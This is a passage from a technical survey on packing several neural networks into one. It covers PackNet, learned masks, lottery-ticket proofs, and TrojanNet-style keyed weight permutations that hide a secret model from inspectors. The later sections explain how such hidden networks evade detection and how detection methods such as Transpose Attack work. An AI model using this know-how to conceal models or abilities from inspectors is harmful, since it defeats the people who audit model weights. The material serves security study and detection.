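Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards instead of correct answers. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) tested PackNet on policies for a simulated robot arm. The arm went through a list of ten tasks twice, including hammering, closing a tap and unplugging a peg, and practised each task for a million steps each time. Each policy received 12 numbers describing the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal. The network had four layers of 256 neurons, or about 200,000 weights without the output layers, and each of the twenty policies kept 5% of those weights.

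The share of weights that can be pruned from a control policy depends on the task. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a simulated one-legged robot began to perform worse when about 40% of the weights were pruned, while a two-legged one tolerated about 70%. The method in *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) removed at least half the parameters in three environments and kept at least 95% of the large network's score. Neither result suggests that 5% of a network is enough for a policy on its own, though a small share of a large network may be.

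After all twenty tasks, PackNet's average success rate was 80%, with no measurable forgetting. The next best method for learning tasks in sequence reached 60%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 5%. Training one network on the ten different tasks together gave 65% at best. PackNet had to be given the identity of each task, and Wołczyk and colleagues note that a policy could not have inferred it from its 12 inputs.

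They compared the speed of learning with that of a separate network trained from scratch. If A is the average success rate over the course of training on a task, and B is the same average for the separate network, the forward transfer is

(A − B) / (1 − B)

For example, if B is 0.6 and A is 0.7, the forward transfer is 0.25. A negative value means the packed policy learned more slowly. PackNet averaged 0.19, so its policies generally learned faster than separate ones. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated from fine-tuning on pairs of tasks that a method making good use of earlier tasks should reach at least 0.46.

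The repeated tasks give the best evidence for separating the effect of reusing earlier weights from the effect of having free ones. When a task was repeated, the network still contained a complete solution to it, but PackNet treated the task as new. On the first six repeats, forward transfer was on average 0.07 higher than the first time. On the last four it was 0.32 lower, with large drops for pushing, placing an object on a shelf and unplugging a peg. These four tasks began with 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the weights free.

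A shortage of free weights is a more likely cause of this pattern than unsuitable frozen weights. Every repeat had to use the weights of nine other tasks added since its first appearance, so if those weights were the problem, the early repeats should have suffered as much as the late ones. Fine-tuning, which freezes nothing, also learned more slowly the second time, but its losses were not concentrated at the end. However, learning to close a window did not slow down at all, even with only 10% of the weights free.

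Frozen weights can hinder learning even when the network has plenty of spare capacity. Wołczyk and colleagues chose sequences of three tasks in which the first helps with the third but the second does not. Going directly from the first task to the third gave an average forward transfer of 0.57. With the second task in between, it was 0.19 with PackNet and 0.40 with fine-tuning. In one sequence, learning to close a window gave a forward transfer of 0.80 to unplugging a peg. After an intervening task of pressing a handle, fine-tuning still reached 0.79, but PackNet reached only 0.11, although it had kept the window policy intact. The peg policy had to use the handle weights as well, and Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that this may have been enough to hinder it.

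Each new task in PackNet must therefore reuse the weights of earlier tasks, which can help or hurt, so the order of tasks matters. On the ten tasks in their standard order, PackNet's success rate was 83% and its forward transfer was 0.21. Over twenty random orders, the averages were 72% and −0.04. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, lists poor scaling to long sequences as a weakness of methods that give tasks separate parts of a network. In *Continual World*, however, PackNet still succeeded 70% of the time on thirty different tasks in random orders.

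### Later tests on policies

PackNet compares less well with separate networks that were also trained on earlier tasks. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024) fine-tuned a network on one task after another and saved a complete copy after each. They tested this method and PackNet on a revised version of the twenty robot tasks and on different playing modes of two Atari games.

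| Tasks | PackNet success | Saved copies' success | PackNet forward transfer | Saved copies' forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 20 tasks | 24% | 37% | −0.67 | −0.21 |
| Space Invaders, 10 modes | 63% | 99% | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Freeway, 7 modes | 51% | 81% | 0.31 | 0.64 |

PackNet learned the modes of one game faster than networks starting from scratch. But even though the modes have much in common, it gained only about half as much from reuse as fine-tuning did, and its final success rates were 30 to 36 points lower. PackNet can adapt only the free weights to a new mode, while fine-tuning can adapt all of them. Malagón and colleagues describe this limited ability to learn as a trade-off of methods that prevent forgetting by dividing up a network.

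The robot results vary too much between studies for any one success rate to show how much performance is lost by using PackNet. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PackNet reached 29% on the ten-task sequence, over three runs. Progressive networks, which add a new network for every task, reached 33%, a difference well within measurement error. If adding a whole network per task barely helped, most of PackNet's shortfall from the 83% in *Continual World* must come from how the policies were trained.

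Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation*, changed both the amount of free room and the influence of the frozen weights. Their method, SSDE, chooses neurons for each task in advance. It picks some according to how similar the task's written description is to those of other tasks, which encourages reuse, and others at random to make sure that the task has enough weights to train. Each layer then computes

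new weights × input + β × frozen weights × input

where a smaller β stops the frozen weights from dominating the result. SSDE also resets trainable weights attached to neurons that have stopped responding to changes in the input.

On the original ten robot tasks, SSDE succeeded 95% of the time and PackNet 83%. On the twenty-task sequence, the rates were 87% and 80%. SSDE's lead was smaller on the revised version of the ten tasks, at 87% to 82%. When Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, performance fell most without the scheme that reserves trainable weights for each task. Reserving trainable weights seems to matter more than restraining the frozen ones, at least on these tasks.

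Large pretrained robot models can keep several skills without dividing their weights. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), GR00T N1.5 learned sequences of tasks from demonstrations while also training on about a fifth of the data from earlier tasks, a method called rehearsal. Its success rate on earlier tasks fell by 2.7 points on average, compared with 24.5 points for a small network trained from scratch. Without rehearsal, the large model forgot most of what it had learned on the two sets of tasks tested, so size and pretraining alone did not protect the old skills. The skills also share pretrained features, so this is multi-task learning rather than independent policies in one network.

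## Choosing a sub-network with a learned mask

PackNet trains new weights for each task, and its masks only record which task uses which weights. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) instead freezes a trained network and learns only a mask and an output layer for each new task, so a new task can't damage an earlier one and the network never runs out of free weights.

### Learning zeros and ones by gradient descent

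A masked layer computes

y = (W ⊙ M)x

where M is the mask and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Even four weights allow sixteen masks. From the weights (0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1), one mask makes the filter (0.1, 0, 0, 1) and another makes (0, 0.9, −0.5, 0).

Gradient descent works by small changes, so it can't directly learn a mask that contains only zeros and ones. Mallya and colleagues therefore give every weight a score, which is an ordinary real number. The mask keeps the weight if its score reaches a threshold and removes it otherwise. But a tiny change in a score almost never carries it across the threshold, so it leaves the loss unchanged and the true gradient is zero. Their solution is to calculate how the loss would respond to a change in the mask entry, and then to update the score with that number as if the threshold were not there. This trick is known as the straight-through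 estimator. For a weight w that connects the input x to a neuron with the sum y, the number is

∂L/∂y × w × x

Suppose w is 0.5, x is 2 and ∂L/∂y is −0.3, so a larger sum would lower the loss. Their product is −0.3. If the score is 0.004 and the threshold is 0.005, a gradient step of size 0.01 adds 0.003 to the score, bringing it to 0.007, and the weight switches on. The formula doesn't depend on whether the weight is currently on or off, so training can switch a removed weight back on. After training, the program discards the scores and saves only the mask.

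The number is only a noisy estimate of the effect of changing a score. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) warns that the estimate can bias and slow the search for a mask. The starting scores also affect the result. Mallya and colleagues set every score to 0.01, above the threshold, so training began with the complete network. Starting with half the weights switched off gave worse results.

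### Masks over a trained network

Mallya and colleagues trained masks for five tasks on networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares the masked networks' errors with those of separate networks, each fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights.

| Task | VGG-16, masks | VGG-16, separate | ResNet-50, masks | ResNet-50, separate | DenseNet-121, masks | DenseNet-121, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
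| Birds | 20.99% | 21.30% | 18.41% | 17.17% | 19.50% | 18.08% |
| Cars | 11.87% | 12.49% | 10.38% | 8.17% | 10.87% | 8.64% |
| Flowers | 7.19% | 7.35% | 5.23% | 3.44% | 5.31% | 3.49% |
| Painters | 29.91% | 29.84% | 28.67% | 24.40% | 29.56% | 23.59% |
| Sketches | 22.70% | 23.54% | 20.09% | 19.22% | 20.30% | 19.48% |

On VGG-16, masks did slightly better than separate networks on four of the five tasks. Mallya and colleagues think that a mask's limited freedom protects against overfitting. On two more modern designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the error with masks was about two points higher on average, and four to six points higher for recognising painters. Part of that gap came from normalization layers, which rescale features using constants fitted to ImageNet. Giving each task its own constants took about 1 MB of extra storage and reduced the error on painters to 25.92% in ResNet-50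 and 25.90% in DenseNet-121.

A mask needs one bit per weight, while an ordinary weight takes 32 bits, so each new task adds about 3% to the size of the network. VGG-16 with all five masks took 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six separate networks. PackNet took a little less, 587 MB. The order in which tasks are added makes no difference with masks, but PackNet's error on birds was 22.30% when birds came first and 29.69% when they came fifth.

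The masks leave most of the weights in place. On VGG-16, the mask for flowers removed 4.5% of them, the one for birds 14% and the one for painters 34%. For tasks similar to ImageNet, the early layers stayed almost intact. The added tasks are therefore independent of one another, but they all depend on the ImageNet model's features. On ResNet-50, the bird classifier's error rose from 18.41% over ImageNet weights to 28.50% over weights trained to recognise scenes and 66.24% over random weights.

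Masks of zeros and ones don't suit every trained network either. *SLE-FNO* (2026) tried Piggyback on networks called Fourier neural operators, and rounding the learned masks to zeros and ones greatly reduced accuracy on new tasks.

### Why random weights are enough

Piggyback's ResNet-50 had an error of 71.48% on ImageNet when the mask was learned over random weights. Guessing among the thousand categories would give 99.9%, so the mask had selected a useful sub-network from untrained weights. Ramanujan and colleagues later did much better, finding a sub-network of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a fully trained ResNet-34, a smaller network. They used a wider network than Piggyback and learned the mask differently, and either change could account for the improvement.

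The idea that such sub-networks exist is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. The original lottery ticket hypothesis is only that a random network contains a small sub-network that would learn well if trained by itself. In the strong version, the sub-network works without any training of its weights.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof. It approximates each weight of a target network with a random connection that happens to have nearly the same value. Matching one weight to within 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand draws, so the method needs a great many random connections. The random network must be twice as deep as the target, and its width must grow polynomially with the target's width and depth.

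*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction that needs far fewer random weights, because it adds several together to imitate one target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.34 and the random weights are 0.82, −0.61, 0.27, −0.15 and 0.44. The closest single weight, 0.27, misses by 0.07. Keeping the first four gives a sum of 0.33, which misses by 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each further number doubles the count, so the number of random weights needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

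Their theorem covers target networks with width d and depth l whose layers never lengthen a vector, for inputs of length at most 1. Take a random network of depth 2l, with weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1, and a width of about

C × d × log(d²l / min(ε, δ))

where C is a fixed constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With probability at least 1 − δ, masks alone can turn this network into any of the target networks, with an error of at most ε. For a target with a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10, and with ε and δ both set to 0.01, the logarithm is about 21. The random network must then be 21C times as wide as the target. By Pensia and colleagues' account, the earlier proof required a factor of order d⁴l², which is 10¹⁴ here even before the allowance for precision. They also proved that some two-layer targets can't be imitated by a random two-layer network unless its width is at least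 of order d log(1/ε), so no cleverer construction could remove the logarithm in that case.

The theorem matters for packing because one random network works for all the targets at once. It can host any number of unrelated models if each has its own mask, and the models then differ only in their masks.

A proof that good masks exist doesn't show how to find them. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient method can be guaranteed to find the best mask for every problem. Ordinary training has the same limitation but usually works anyway. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of these sub-networks as settled and finding them reliably as the open problem. It modifies Edge-Popup, the method of Ramanujan and colleagues, and reports reliable results with about as much computation as standard training.

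The mask must be able to remove individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole neurons from a random two-layer network is no more powerful than training only an output layer on top of random features.

### A hundred tasks over random weights

Wortsman and colleagues packed a hundred tasks into one ResNet-50 with random weights. They split the thousand categories of ImageNet into a hundred sets of ten and learned a mask for each set with Edge-Popup. This method ranks the weights in each layer by score and keeps a chosen percentage from the top, instead of applying a fixed threshold. Every weight in a layer is either +c or −c for some constant c, with the signs drawn at random. A short random seed can regenerate all the weights, so they need practically no storage.

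| Method | Average accuracy | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 92.55% | 10,223 MB |
| Masks, largest setting | 89.58% | 195 MB |
| Masks, middle setting | 88.68% | 101 MB |
| Masks, smallest setting | 86.37% | 65.5 MB |
| BatchE | 81.50% | 125 MB |

BatchE, an earlier method, trains one network on the first task and learns a small rescaling of its weights for each later task. The three mask settings keep different numbers of weights. The largest takes about one fifty-second of the space that separate networks need, and its accuracy is 2.97 points lower. In the middle setting, a hundred classifiers take less space than one ordinary ResNet-50 (102 MB).

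The storage saving looks larger than it should, because each separate network is a full ResNet-50 with 32-bit weights, and telling ten categories apart surely needs less storage than that. Pruned separate networks would be a fairer baseline. The accuracy comparison, however, puts the masks at a disadvantage, because the separate network for each task had also learned from all the earlier tasks.

In a second experiment, Wortsman and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into twenty tasks of five categories each. A random network with a newly trained output layer for each task reached 50.00% accuracy, and learned masks raised this to 89.57%. When each new mask started from the average of the earlier ones, accuracy rose to 91.66%, about the same as separate networks (91.62%). Earlier tasks thus helped in training later ones, although each finished mask works without the others. *How to Find and Reuse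 Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) takes this reuse further in reinforcement learning. Its method stores each policy as a mask over frozen weights, combines the stored masks while learning a new task, and saves the combination as the next policy.

For the hundred ImageNet tasks, Wortsman and colleagues gave the program the task each image came from. They withheld this information in their experiments with handwritten digits.

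### Inferring the task from the image

The test used the 2,500 permuted-MNIST tasks, and the program had to work out from a single image which task it was seeing. A wrong choice of mask counted as a wrong answer. It proceeds as follows:

1. Give each of the k masks a share αᵢ of 1/k, and blend the masks according to their shares. A weight that 40% of the masks keep is multiplied by 0.4.
2. Run the image through the network with the blended mask to get a probability p for each possible answer.
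3. Calculate the entropy of the output, H = −Σ p log p. Ten equally likely answers give an entropy of 2.3. If one answer has a probability of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.5.
4. Calculate the derivative of H with respect to each share, ∂H/∂αᵢ. A negative value means that a larger share for that mask would make the output more confident.
5. Choose the mask with the most negative derivative and run the image again with that mask alone.

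The method assumes that the network's predictions will be confident when it uses a mask trained on the same kind of image. For unrelated tasks, Wortsman and colleagues sketch why one derivative should be enough to identify the right mask. A mask trained on another task keeps positive and negative weights about equally often in relation to the new image, so its effects roughly cancel on average. The right mask kept the weights that tended to lower the loss on images like this one, so increasing its share has a consistent effect.

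Extra output neurons made the choice of mask much more reliable. These neurons never stand for a correct answer, so training lowers their values under each mask, but only for images from that mask's task. In a test with 250 tasks and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, ten outputs stood for digits. Accuracy was 57.03% with 25 outputs in total and 95.66% with 200.

A smaller network, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, learned all 2,500 tasks with an average accuracy of 93.45%, compared with 94.71% for separate networks. Its average after 500 tasks was 93.49%, so choosing among five times as many masks added hardly any errors. Results on the same type of network show how this method differs from the most accurate version of parameter superposition, which uses full rotations as keys.

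| Tasks learned | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, task inferred | 93.65% | 93.68% | 93.68% | 93.62% |
| Superposition, key supplied | 94.80% | 83.58% | 64.62% | 36.74% |
| Separate networks | 94.94% | 95.01% | 94.99% | 94.86% |

With ten tasks, superposition was more accurate than the masks. But its interference grew with every model added, while the masks caused none. Superposition's accuracy fell more slowly in the wider network, consistent with the formula for its noise, and was 61.11% after 250 tasks.

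The program worked even without a signal during training that the task had changed. If all the derivatives were nearly equal, so that no existing mask stood out, it started a new mask. Accuracy was 93.45% after 2,000 tasks and 92.54% after 2,500, when the program reached its limit on the number of masks.

Similar tasks are harder to tell apart. Wortsman and colleagues tested 36 tasks made by rotating digits in steps of ten degrees. They used 128 images at a time and chose the mask through repeated elimination instead of in a single step. Each round discards the half of the masks with the least promising derivatives and blends the rest again. This gave 96.13% accuracy, compared with 98.01% for separate networks. They acknowledge that the method has trouble with harder and less uniform problems, where a mask may produce confident but wrong predictions for images from another task.

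The experiment shows that, at least for simple and uniform tasks, the image and the masks together contain enough information to identify the task, so selection needs neither an outside label nor a separately trained recogniser. But a program outside the network makes the selection. It stores the masks, blends them, calculates the derivatives, and runs the network again with the winning mask. A network that chose between two policies on its own would have to do so during its normal computation, which these networks do not do.

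The masks also take up far more room than the network. The smaller network has about 315,000 weights, which would fill 1.3 MB, while 2,500 masks at one bit per weight take up 99 MB. The program has to read every mask each time it chooses one. By the chain rule, the derivative for a mask is a sum with one term for each weight the mask keeps, so the work grows with the number of masks even though the image passes through the network only once before the choice. For a single image in a fully connected network like this one, the sums take about as much arithmetic as trying every mask in turn. The shortcut saves more in convolutional networks, which use each weight many times per image.

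To avoid keeping a growing list of masks, Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing them in a Hopfield network, a memory that can recover a complete pattern from an approximate one. With five tasks, each to tell two digits apart, about thirty steps of gradient descent recovered the right mask, and accuracy averaged 97.43%. The Hopfield network has a fixed size, but it is about as large as the host network, and recovering a mask is still a separate procedure.

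### Masks on language models

*Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) learned masks for the text-analysis models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The eleven tasks included labelling parts of speech, classifying news articles and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The paper reports results comparable to fine-tuning, with about 3% of the storage per task. Starting with 3 to 10% of the weights switched off generally worked well, but starting with 95% off did badly because it discarded most of what the model had learned.

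They also found that test accuracy barely changed along a straight line from a masked model's weights to a fine-tuned model's weights. This suggests that masking a trained language model reaches much the same solution as fine-tuning it, so the mask is better thought of as an adjustment to the existing model than as a second model.

Masks have even improved the accuracy of larger models. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics, programming or instruction following until further training made them worse. They then froze the weights and learned a mask on the same data. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

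| Test | Fine-tuned model | With a learned mask | With a random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.8 | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 51.0 | 53.5 | 48.2 |
| IF-Eval (instructions) | 59.6 | 65.6 | 58.8 |

Continued fine-tuning lowered all three scores, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. The random masks lowered scores by only 0.8 to 2.8 points, which suggests that the removed weights mattered little. But each mask refines a model that had already learned the task, so the accuracy gain is weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by adding an unrelated task. Zhang and colleagues also report gains from fine-tuning a single model on all three subjects and then learning a mask for one of them. That comes closer to packing, since one set of weights could serve several masks, but the model had already learned every task before it was masked. *Rethinking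 Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle both images and text, again with masks over pretrained weights.

Masks can also isolate a simple function that a language model already contains. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) learned masks that reduce a model to predicting the next token from the current one alone. Such a sub-network is part of how the model works rather than an independent model stored alongside it.

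Packing an independent language model would mean finding it in weights that had not already learned the task. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* that such sub-networks exist in random transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Their proof uses the fact that attention multiplies two weight matrices, called query and key (a different sense of "key" from the selectors in superposition), so the random matrices only have to approximate the target model's product, not each of its matrices. For a fixed precision, the proof requires each attention head to have an inner dimension of order d log(Hd^(3/2)), where d is the size of the input and H is the number of heads. In their experiments, the approximation error fell exponentially as they widened the random network. The theorem for whole transformers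 leaves out normalization layers, which language models normally have, and it doesn't establish how accurate a mask found by training would be.

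## A second network hidden in a host network's weights

Masks separate models by switching weights off, but a permutation can separate them while every model uses every weight. Guo and colleagues used permutations to pack image classifiers together, and presented the method as a warning about industrial espionage. An employee could train a confidential model into the weights of a harmless one due for public release, and an accomplice with the key could recover it. Guo and colleagues call the hidden network a TrojanNet. They also measured capacity by comparing each packed model with a network of the same size trained on one task alone.

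### One set of weights in two orders

Suppose a neuron has the weights (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1). The public task uses them in this order. The secret task uses them in an order set by the key, which might be (0.8, 0.5, 0.1, −1.2). On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the neuron's sum is −0.7 in the public order and 1.3 in the secret one.

Each training step uses one batch of examples from each task. The program runs the public batch through the network with the weights in their stored order, then shuffles the weights and runs the secret batch. It reverses the shuffle on the secret task's gradient so that both gradients refer to the same stored weights, then adds the two. In the example, the weight 0.5 comes first in the public order and second in the secret one. If its public gradient is −0.2 and its secret gradient is 0.3, the sum is 0.1, so gradient descent lowers the weight a little. This helps the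 secret task but hurts the public one. The gradients also conflict at other weights, but a network with millions of weights has many settings that work for both tasks.

All the models here can adjust to one another, unlike the superposed models of Cheung and colleagues, which learned one after another. But this adjustment requires the data for every task throughout training.

As in *RanDeS*, the key can be a short seed, here of a few hundred bits. The hidden network must have the same architecture as the host, and *Transpose Attack* (2023), which describes a different way of hiding a model, points out that this restricts the secret task to inputs and outputs of the same size. (Guo and colleagues do allow a secret task with fewer categories, which simply leaves some outputs unused.)

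### What the extra networks cost

Guo and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and photographs of German traffic signs. They trained it on every pair of tasks, and then on all four together, with a different shuffle for each task. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. For pairs, it gives each task's worst result among its three possible partners.

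| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, one task | 94.45% | 75.14% | 97.94% | 97.61% |
| Batch normalization, worst pair | 94.00% | 75.15% | 97.74% | 97.25% |
| Batch normalization, four tasks | 93.83% | 74.89% | 97.73% | 97.52% |
| Group normalization, one task | 93.35% | 68.22% | 97.87% | 97.83% |
| Group normalization, worst pair | 92.48% | 68.82% | 96.95% | 97.54% |
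| Group normalization, four tasks | 90.04% | 65.81% | 96.75% | 97.11% |

With batch normalization, no task in a pair lost more than 0.45 points of accuracy, and CIFAR-100 lost none. With four tasks in the network, the largest loss was 0.62 points. When the network output a house number's digit as a single number instead of choosing among ten categories, accuracy fell further, from 95.82% to 94.04%, with traffic signs as the partner task. It fell by less than half a point with either of the other two partners.

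Group normalization provides a stricter test of sharing than batch normalization. With batch normalization, each task needs its own stored constants for rescaling features, because the features differ from one shuffle to another. Such private constants had already helped Mallya and colleagues' masked networks. Group normalization calculates the rescaling afresh for each image and needs no stored statistics. With it, pairs of tasks still lost less than a point of accuracy, but four tasks together lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.31 points. The error rose from 6.65% to 9.96%, and the errors on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers increased by about half. Part of the difference between the batch and group normalization results may come from how the two methods train, since the experiment did not vary the private constants alone.

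### Each network gets a share of the capacity

Guo and colleagues trained up to ten shuffled networks in one host, all on the same task, to see how many could share its weights. With ten keys, the average network lost 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. ResNet-18, a smaller network in the same family, lost more than ResNet-50 throughout.

They compared these networks with hashed networks, which compress a single model. A hash function (a fixed rule that scatters items among bins) assigns every connection in the network to a bin, and all the connections in a bin share one weight. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters. At a compression rate of one tenth, they share about 2.6 million values, so when training changes one connection's weight, it also changes the weights of about nine others.

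K shuffled networks should be compared with a hashed network compressed to 1/K, because both have one free number for every K connections. The hashed network uses each stored number in about K places within one model, while the host uses each stored weight once in each of K models. Guo and colleagues found that the two had similar accuracy on both datasets for one, two, three, five and ten keys. Each of the K hidden networks therefore seems to behave like a network with 1/K of the host's capacity.

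By this measure, ten networks each get a tenth of the host's capacity. Accuracy drops only slightly because a tenth of ResNet-50 is nearly enough for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures. The drop was about twice as large on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories. A host that was already short of capacity for its public task should lose more accuracy with each added network, and the results for ResNet-18 are consistent with this.

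The 1/K figure is approximate. Guo and colleagues infer it from matching accuracies, but a tenfold cut in capacity lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, so a moderate difference in capacity would be hard to notice. All K networks also had the same task, so nothing favored an unequal split. With one easy and one difficult task, the sum of the losses might be lowest when the difficult one uses most of the capacity. *Matryoshka*, a later and broadly similar attack, reports much more capacity, enough to hide eight secret models, or one 26 times larger, with almost no loss in the host's performance.

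### Keyed shuffles in language models

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, adapted the idea to language models for a legitimate purpose. They want to let a developer publish a model's weights while reserving some abilities for users who hold a key. Their models have 180 million and 650 million parameters. The key moves only about 5% of each model's parameters, by swapping attention heads and single neurons between layers.

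They first trained the network in both orders on ordinary English text, updating the movable weights only in the keyed order. The public model therefore came to depend mainly on the other 95% of the weights. They then froze those weights and trained the movable ones on private data in the keyed order, with a penalty for changing the public model's predictions.

In the keyed order, the smaller model learned all the facts in 400 invented biographies, while in the public order it answered none correctly. The larger model learned Spanish in the keyed order without getting worse at English, and its Spanish in the public order did not improve. Instruction-following training raised the keyed order's win rate on a standard test from about 50% to above 85%, while the public order's rate fell to about 15%, which is normal for a model without such training.

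Joint training adds about 5% to the computation of pretraining if only every twentieth step includes the keyed order. El Feghali and colleagues found that the public order's loss on English text was the same however often they trained the keyed order.

These results are weaker evidence about packing independent models than the image experiments are. Most of the weights stay in the same place in both orders, so the two versions can share most of their features. The private skill is added to a common language model, much like the fine-tuned differences in *RanDeS*, so the capacity it uses doesn't indicate how much a second complete model would need.

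### Searching for a secret shuffle

Guo and colleagues assume an inspector who has the weights, understands the method and knows which secret task to suspect, but doesn't have the key. If the host had learned the second task by ordinary multi-task training, the inspector could detect this by running test examples through it. This test fails on a shuffled network, because the host does no better on the secret task than a random network when its weights are in the public order or wrongly shuffled. The inspector can't feasibly try every shuffle, since one convolutional layer of ResNet-50 can have 36,864 weights, which have about 10^152,336 possible orders.

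The inspector must decide whether any permutation of a network's weights brings its average loss on a set of labelled examples below a threshold L. Guo and colleagues prove that this yes-or-no problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, which here means applying the permutation and measuring the loss. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method that solved every case of one would make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

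One of the proofs turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a list of variables and a list of clauses, each containing three statements such as "a is true" or "c is false". Solving it means choosing values for the variables so that exactly one statement in every clause holds. The network is a single neuron without a nonlinearity, with one weight per variable, +1 for true or −1 for false. Each clause becomes a training example whose input is 1 for a variable the clause states is true, −1 for one it states is false and 0 for the rest. Each statement that holds adds 1 to the neuron's sum and each one that fails subtracts 1, so the sum is −1 only when exactly one of the three holds. The target output for every example is therefore −1. Arranging a fixed set of weights to give zero loss is then the same as solving the puzzle with a given number of true variables, and trying every possible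 number covers all cases.

Guo and colleagues' theorem shows that no fast method can detect a hidden network in every case, if NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as is widely believed. This is weaker than their conclusion that detection is computationally infeasible. The hard cases in the proofs are linear models with specially constructed data, and detecting a network hidden in a trained ResNet-50 may be much easier. Proofs meant to guarantee secrecy need a stronger assumption, that some problem is hard in typical random cases. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) relies on such an assumption for a different kind of hidden behaviour, which a trigger in the input switches on.

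The theorem also covers only a search over all possible permutations, whereas an inspector needs to consider only those that a key can generate. A key of a few hundred random bits still leaves far too many to try, but a memorable password, which Guo and colleagues mention as a possibility, might not. The theorem also does not rule out detecting the hidden network from some other trace that joint training leaves in the weights.

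### Harmless networks can be shuffled too

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues makes the inspector's question seem less useful, whether or not it is hard to answer. They took one network trained only on a public task, with nothing hidden in it, and a second network trained only on another task. Within each layer, they matched each weight of the first network to a position in the second that held a similar value. The best matching pairs the weights in order of size. Moving the first network's weights to the matched positions produced an approximate copy of the second network.

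| Task after shuffling | Network trained on the task | Shuffled from CIFAR-10 | Shuffled from CIFAR-100 | Shuffled from house numbers | Shuffled from traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.35% | – | 90.6% | 91.46% | 89.51% |
| House numbers | 97.87% | 95.36% | 93.02% | – | 93.45% |

A network trained only on CIFAR-100 could be rearranged to classify CIFAR-10 with 90.6% accuracy. An inspector who flagged any network whose weights could be shuffled to reach 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would therefore flag this harmless network.

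A stricter threshold would separate some hosts from harmless networks, but not all. When Guo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 together with group normalization, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.84%, about two points above the harmless case, so a threshold of 92% would separate those two networks. (Their text gives the error as 8.16%, but the accuracy in their table implies 7.16%.) But when the host held all four tasks, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.04%, lower than that of two of the three harmless networks after shuffling. Any threshold on CIFAR-10 accuracy that caught this host would also flag those two.

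The search that is intractable in theory therefore turned out to be easy in practice, at least for a moderately low loss and an inspector who can train a network on the suspected task. The order of a set of weights can evidently determine much of what a network does. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (Cai, Chen and Qiao, 2024) proves that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of one variable when training only reorders a suitable set of fixed weights. The paper also cites experiments by Qiu and Suda in 2020, in which networks trained by reordering their initial random weights, without changing the values, classified images about as well as ordinarily trained networks or better.

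A matched shuffle specifies a position for every weight, so it can itself encode the second network, with the host supplying little more than a stock of numbers. A short key chosen before training is too small to do this. If an inspector finds a short key that turns the host into a good classifier for another task, someone almost certainly trained the host to work that way. Finding only that some good shuffle exists is weaker evidence, because the host may well have been trained only for its own task.

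### Detection and removal since 2020

*Transpose Attack* reports the most successful detection of a hidden second model, though this kind of model is easier to find. The hidden model runs when the layers are applied in reverse order with transposed weight matrices, and it reproduces memorized training images. To test a suspect network, the inspector runs it backwards and adjusts the input by gradient descent until the output is as close as possible to the average training image. A network that has memorized images gets much closer than an ordinary one. The test separated the two perfectly for four types of network and scored 0.95 for the fifth, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

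The test works because the inspector knows how to run the second model and roughly what it should produce. In a TrojanNet, a keyed shuffle hides how to run the second model, so the test doesn't work there.

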